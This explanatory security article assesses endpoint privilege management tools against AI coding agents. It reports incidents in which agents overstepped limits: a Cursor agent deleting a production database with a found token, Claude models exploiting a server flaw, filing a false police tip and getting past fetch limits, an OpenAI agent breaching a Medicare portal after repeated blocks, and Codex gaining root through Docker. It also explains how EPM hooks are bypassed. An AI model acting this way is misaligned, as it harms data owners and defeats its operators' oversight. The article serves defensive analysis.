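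Delinea's software blocks file access by placing a hook, a small piece of checking code, on the standard Windows functions that programs use to open files. Node.js opens files through lower-level calls, so the hook doesn't run and the access isn't blocked. Delinea advises customers to stop the agent from launching or to confine it with access lists. Stopping the launch works but leaves the developer without an agent, and access lists help only once the agent has its own account or container.

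An agent may read files in more than one way. When a Node.js agent starts PowerShell to read a file, the hook can work there if the policy covers PowerShell. An administrator testing a file rule should have the agent try both its built-in file reader and a shell command. Agents on other runtimes, such as Bun, need the same test because Delinea documents the gap only for Node.js.

EPM rules don't apply to individual processes inside WSL or Docker either. A well-configured container still limits the agent, but WSL by default gives Linux programs access to the user's Windows files. If a developer works entirely in WSL and runs the agent there too, EPM covers almost none of that work. A separate Linux user for the agent inside WSL would then limit the agent more than another Windows rule would.

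Neither vendor's product inspects network traffic. A secure web gateway, a server through which a company routes its web traffic, can block destinations and, if the company lets it decrypt the traffic, examine the contents. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving the company, often by matching patterns such as card numbers. If an agent rewrites a customer list as prose, these patterns may match little of it, even if the agent isn't trying to hide the data.

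Delinea's suggestions for the missing network, registry and encryption hooks also include BitLocker, which encrypts a drive so that a thief can't read it. BitLocker doesn't stop a program from encrypting a signed-in user's documents. Backups that the user's account can't delete protect better against that risk.

Browser extensions are easier to control than editor extensions. Delinea's software lists the installed ones, scores the permissions they request and marks AI extensions as confirmed or suspected. It then allows or denies them through the browser's own policy system, so it doesn't have to work out which extension made a particular request.

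BeyondTrust also warns that if an organisation leaves developer tools unrestricted, people can use them to install many personal agents, and EPM has less control over which agents run. For example, if a company approves one coding agent but lets everyone install any npm package, employees can install other agents through npm.

### A production database deleted with a saved token

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder, Jer Crane, was using the Cursor agent with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

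PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it had decided that doing so was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

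According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account and concedes that Railway hadn't made the narrower options obvious. The last available backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered all the data.

None of these accounts mentions EPM software on the computer. Such software would have had no elevation request to check, but it could have intercepted the attempt to open the file that contained the token and the launch of curl, the command-line program that sent the deletion request.

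A file rule would have worked only if someone had listed that file, which seems unlikely because its owner thought the token was for routine domain work. A policy that permits only named commands is more promising, because it would have held curl for approval. The prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier that didn't show whether the volume was in staging or production. A developer who read the prompt carefully would probably have refused, but people often approve prompts without reading them carefully, so a refusal was not guaranteed.

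On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that volume deletions through its API would become final only after 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. This fix doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and it protects a customer whichever program holds the token and whether or not the laptop has EPM.

Narrower tokens would also help, but perhaps only partly. Railway can limit a token to one project and one environment, so a token limited to staging could not have affected production. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to limit a token to particular operations, so if Crane's domain work involved production, a token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion.

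Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk, so the token that the agent found would not have been there. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so he overstates the protection when he claims that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its own fetch tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

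Most of the cases Search Engine Journal describes come from evaluations, not from work on a managed endpoint. At least one comes from a researcher's internal use of Claude Mythos 5, and there is no indication that EPM software was checking the agent.

On a managed laptop, EPM would have had little to check, because an agent can send web requests from its own process without starting another program, opening a protected file or asking for elevation. A check on tool calls would have had access to the address and contents of each request, but whether it could have stopped the agent depends on the case.

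The check would probably have stopped the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model told them it remembered seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. A rule that holds every form submission would have caught the tip, along with the government forms that other runs submitted by mistake. A list of permitted sites would have blocked the URL shorteners, unless the list included a shortening service.

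The data that tokens give access to is harder to protect this way. In one evaluation, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then queried the map's server directly. No credential was on the agent's computer beforehand, so a rule about credential files would not have helped. A rule restricting which sites the agent could reach would also have failed if it allowed the map and its server, and the task might well have required access to both.

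In the university case, Claude Mythos Preview had permission to use a public analysis tool and ran into an error. It then found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used them to finish the calculation. To stop this, a check would have had to recognise from the contents of a request that it exploited the flaw, even though the agent was supposed to visit the site. Few administrators could write a rule for that in advance.

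Anthropic has since added measures that detect and block these behaviours, and in its test they blocked every reported case. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next workaround may look quite different.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria.

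Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

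OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. The defence minister said the portal held aggregated data, not individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

This agent did not run on a managed endpoint either. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the events happened during internal training and evaluation, and Information Age describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

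On a company laptop, the same agent would not have needed elevated privileges or a saved credential. EPM software might have logged the start of a program that sends web requests, but an agent doing research starts such programs all day. A list of permitted sites would have helped little, because a government statistics portal was an appropriate site for this task.

No plausible EPM rule would have stopped the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had been blocked repeatedly and had found a way round the blocks. A harness could respond to such refusals, for example by pausing the agent after several in a row from the same site. That might have stopped the breach, but it would often interrupt ordinary research, because broken links and login pages also produce refusals.

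The controls most likely to have worked were on the government's server. Fixing the flaw would have kept the agent out. Giving the web service's account access to fewer files would have limited what the agent could read once inside, and might have stopped it from writing any files.

Endpoint logs would not have sped up the discovery much, since the evidence was in the contents of the requests. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach.

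TechRadar reports a related case in which OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics. Like the property map tokens, this key came from outside the endpoint. Even if an organisation removes every secret from its laptops, its agents can still find secrets that others have exposed.

### Root access without sudo

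The best available example of elevation is much less well documented. *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*, a user's report that thunderbong shared on the forum Hacker News in 2026, describes how OpenAI's Codex agent obtained root access through Docker. The user had not given the agent the ability to run sudo. Docker's background service normally runs as root on Linux, so anyone allowed to give it instructions can, in effect, act as root.

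Commenters pointed out that this is an old problem. One recalled the warning in Docker's installation instructions that membership of the `docker` group is equivalent to root access. Another replied that most people install Docker as one item on a long checklist and can't be experts on every package they install. Both are right, and the second comment explains why the problem persists on developers' computers.

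The title suggests that the computer was personal rather than managed. EPM software could have intercepted this action on a managed endpoint, because the agent had to start a Docker command. An elevation policy alone would have missed it, because no process invoked sudo. A rule that blocks or holds Docker commands in the agent's process tree would probably have stopped it, if the product checks program launches on Linux.

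Such a rule causes problems for the many projects that need Docker to run their tests. The organisation could allow only specific Docker commands, run Docker without root, or remove developers from the `docker` group. Whichever it chooses, an audit of administrator rights has to include groups like this one, because a user who has lost sudo but is still in the `docker` group remains an administrator in practice, as does their agent.

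### The EPM service as a target

EPM software needs more privileges than the programs it restricts, because it grants them elevation and must keep them from switching it off. A flaw in it can therefore give an attacker the rights that the organisation took away from its users. The flaw in Keeper's ancestor tracing was one example, and other vendors have had similar problems.

Cyber Security News' *BeyondTrust Windows EPM Vulnerabilities Allows Attackers to Escalate Privileges* (2026) reports two high-severity flaws that BeyondTrust disclosed on 17 August. They differ in what an attacker needs to have already:

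- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40144* (2026) describes a memory error in a component that runs in the Windows kernel. The attack is complex, but it requires only low privileges on the computer.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40145* (2026) describes a support utility to which the product's tamper protection might not fully apply. An attacker needs high privileges to use this one.

A standard user's agent already has the low privileges that the first flaw requires. With a coding agent, an outsider may need only a prompt injection to get a program running on the machine. The need for local access, which security advisories often present as a reassuring limit, may therefore offer less protection.

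Some earlier flaws involved the features that handle elevation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2914* (2026) reports that elevation dialogs in CyberArk's EPM software could allow unauthorised elevation in versions up to 25.10.0. BeyondTrust's *BT25-05* (2025) describes a flaw in challenge-response codes, which let a user obtain elevation with a code from the help desk. Under certain conditions, a local user could add illegitimate codes by manipulating files in their own profile, where the user's agent can normally write too.

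Tenable's *CVE-2026-1232* (2026) lists another way around BeyondTrust's tamper protection, available to someone who already had elevated privileges. Including the fix for that flaw, BeyondTrust customers on Windows needed at least three security updates in about thirteen months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *BeyondTrust security advisory (AV26-826)* (2026) encouraged administrators to apply the August update, version 26.1.2. EPM updates deserve the same urgency as Windows updates.

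BeyondTrust found the August flaws internally, using frontier AI models, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Attackers can use similar models, so customers may have less time to install a fix than they used to.

Whether EPM adds risk overall depends on what it replaces. If everyone would otherwise be an administrator, an agent already needs only one approved consent prompt to gain full control, and an occasional flaw in the EPM software is a much smaller problem. If everyone is a standard user and the help desk handles the few installations by hand, EPM adds a privileged program to every laptop in return for convenience. A small company in that position might reasonably decide against it.

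### One layer among several

Delinea says that most of these objections concern other products. It tells customers to combine its software with DLP, endpoint detection and response (EDR, which looks for signs of an attack on the computer), a secure web gateway and identity tools. BeyondTrust similarly describes EPM as a way to contain privileges that works alongside operating system controls and broader security platforms.

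EPM does a specific job, and its inability to stop data theft is not a good reason to dismiss it. Vendors are fairly honest about its limits in their technical pages.

The reply is weaker when the other layers miss the same activity. In the PocketOS case, a gateway would have recorded an encrypted request from a developer's laptop to the company's own hosting provider. EDR would have recorded curl, which developers use constantly. DLP would have found nothing, because the request exfiltrated no data. The hosting provider received a valid token. Each layer could have treated the request as the developer's own.

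If three security layers each miss one harmful action in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same actions because each accepts whatever the user's credentials allow, the figure stays at 20%, and the second and third layers add no protection. Real layers fall somewhere in between. Before buying another layer, an organisation should ask what information the new layer would use that the existing ones don't.

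The vendors' lists also leave out the controls that mattered most in these incidents. A 48-hour delay on deletion would have made the PocketOS loss easy to reverse, and a repaired server would have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal. In Philadelphia, the police department's filtering marked the false tip as spam. The owner of the remote service runs each of these controls, so the company that owns the laptop can only choose services that have them.

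A company has more influence within its own systems. Express Computer reports that incident responders advise treating each developer's laptop as a store of credentials, dealing first with the credentials that give the most access, and shortening the life of any that have to stay. This reduces the damage whether or not the software can tell the agent from its user, so it belongs beside EPM in any plan for coding agents.

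In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, who runs security at the data company Immuta, doubts claims that managing an agent's identity is enough to secure what it does. He would ask a vendor to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data that its task doesn't require, and whether the product prevents the access or only reports it afterwards. An EPM vendor may have to answer that its software does neither when the user has the right to open the data. The buyer can then ask the vendor of the next layer the same question.
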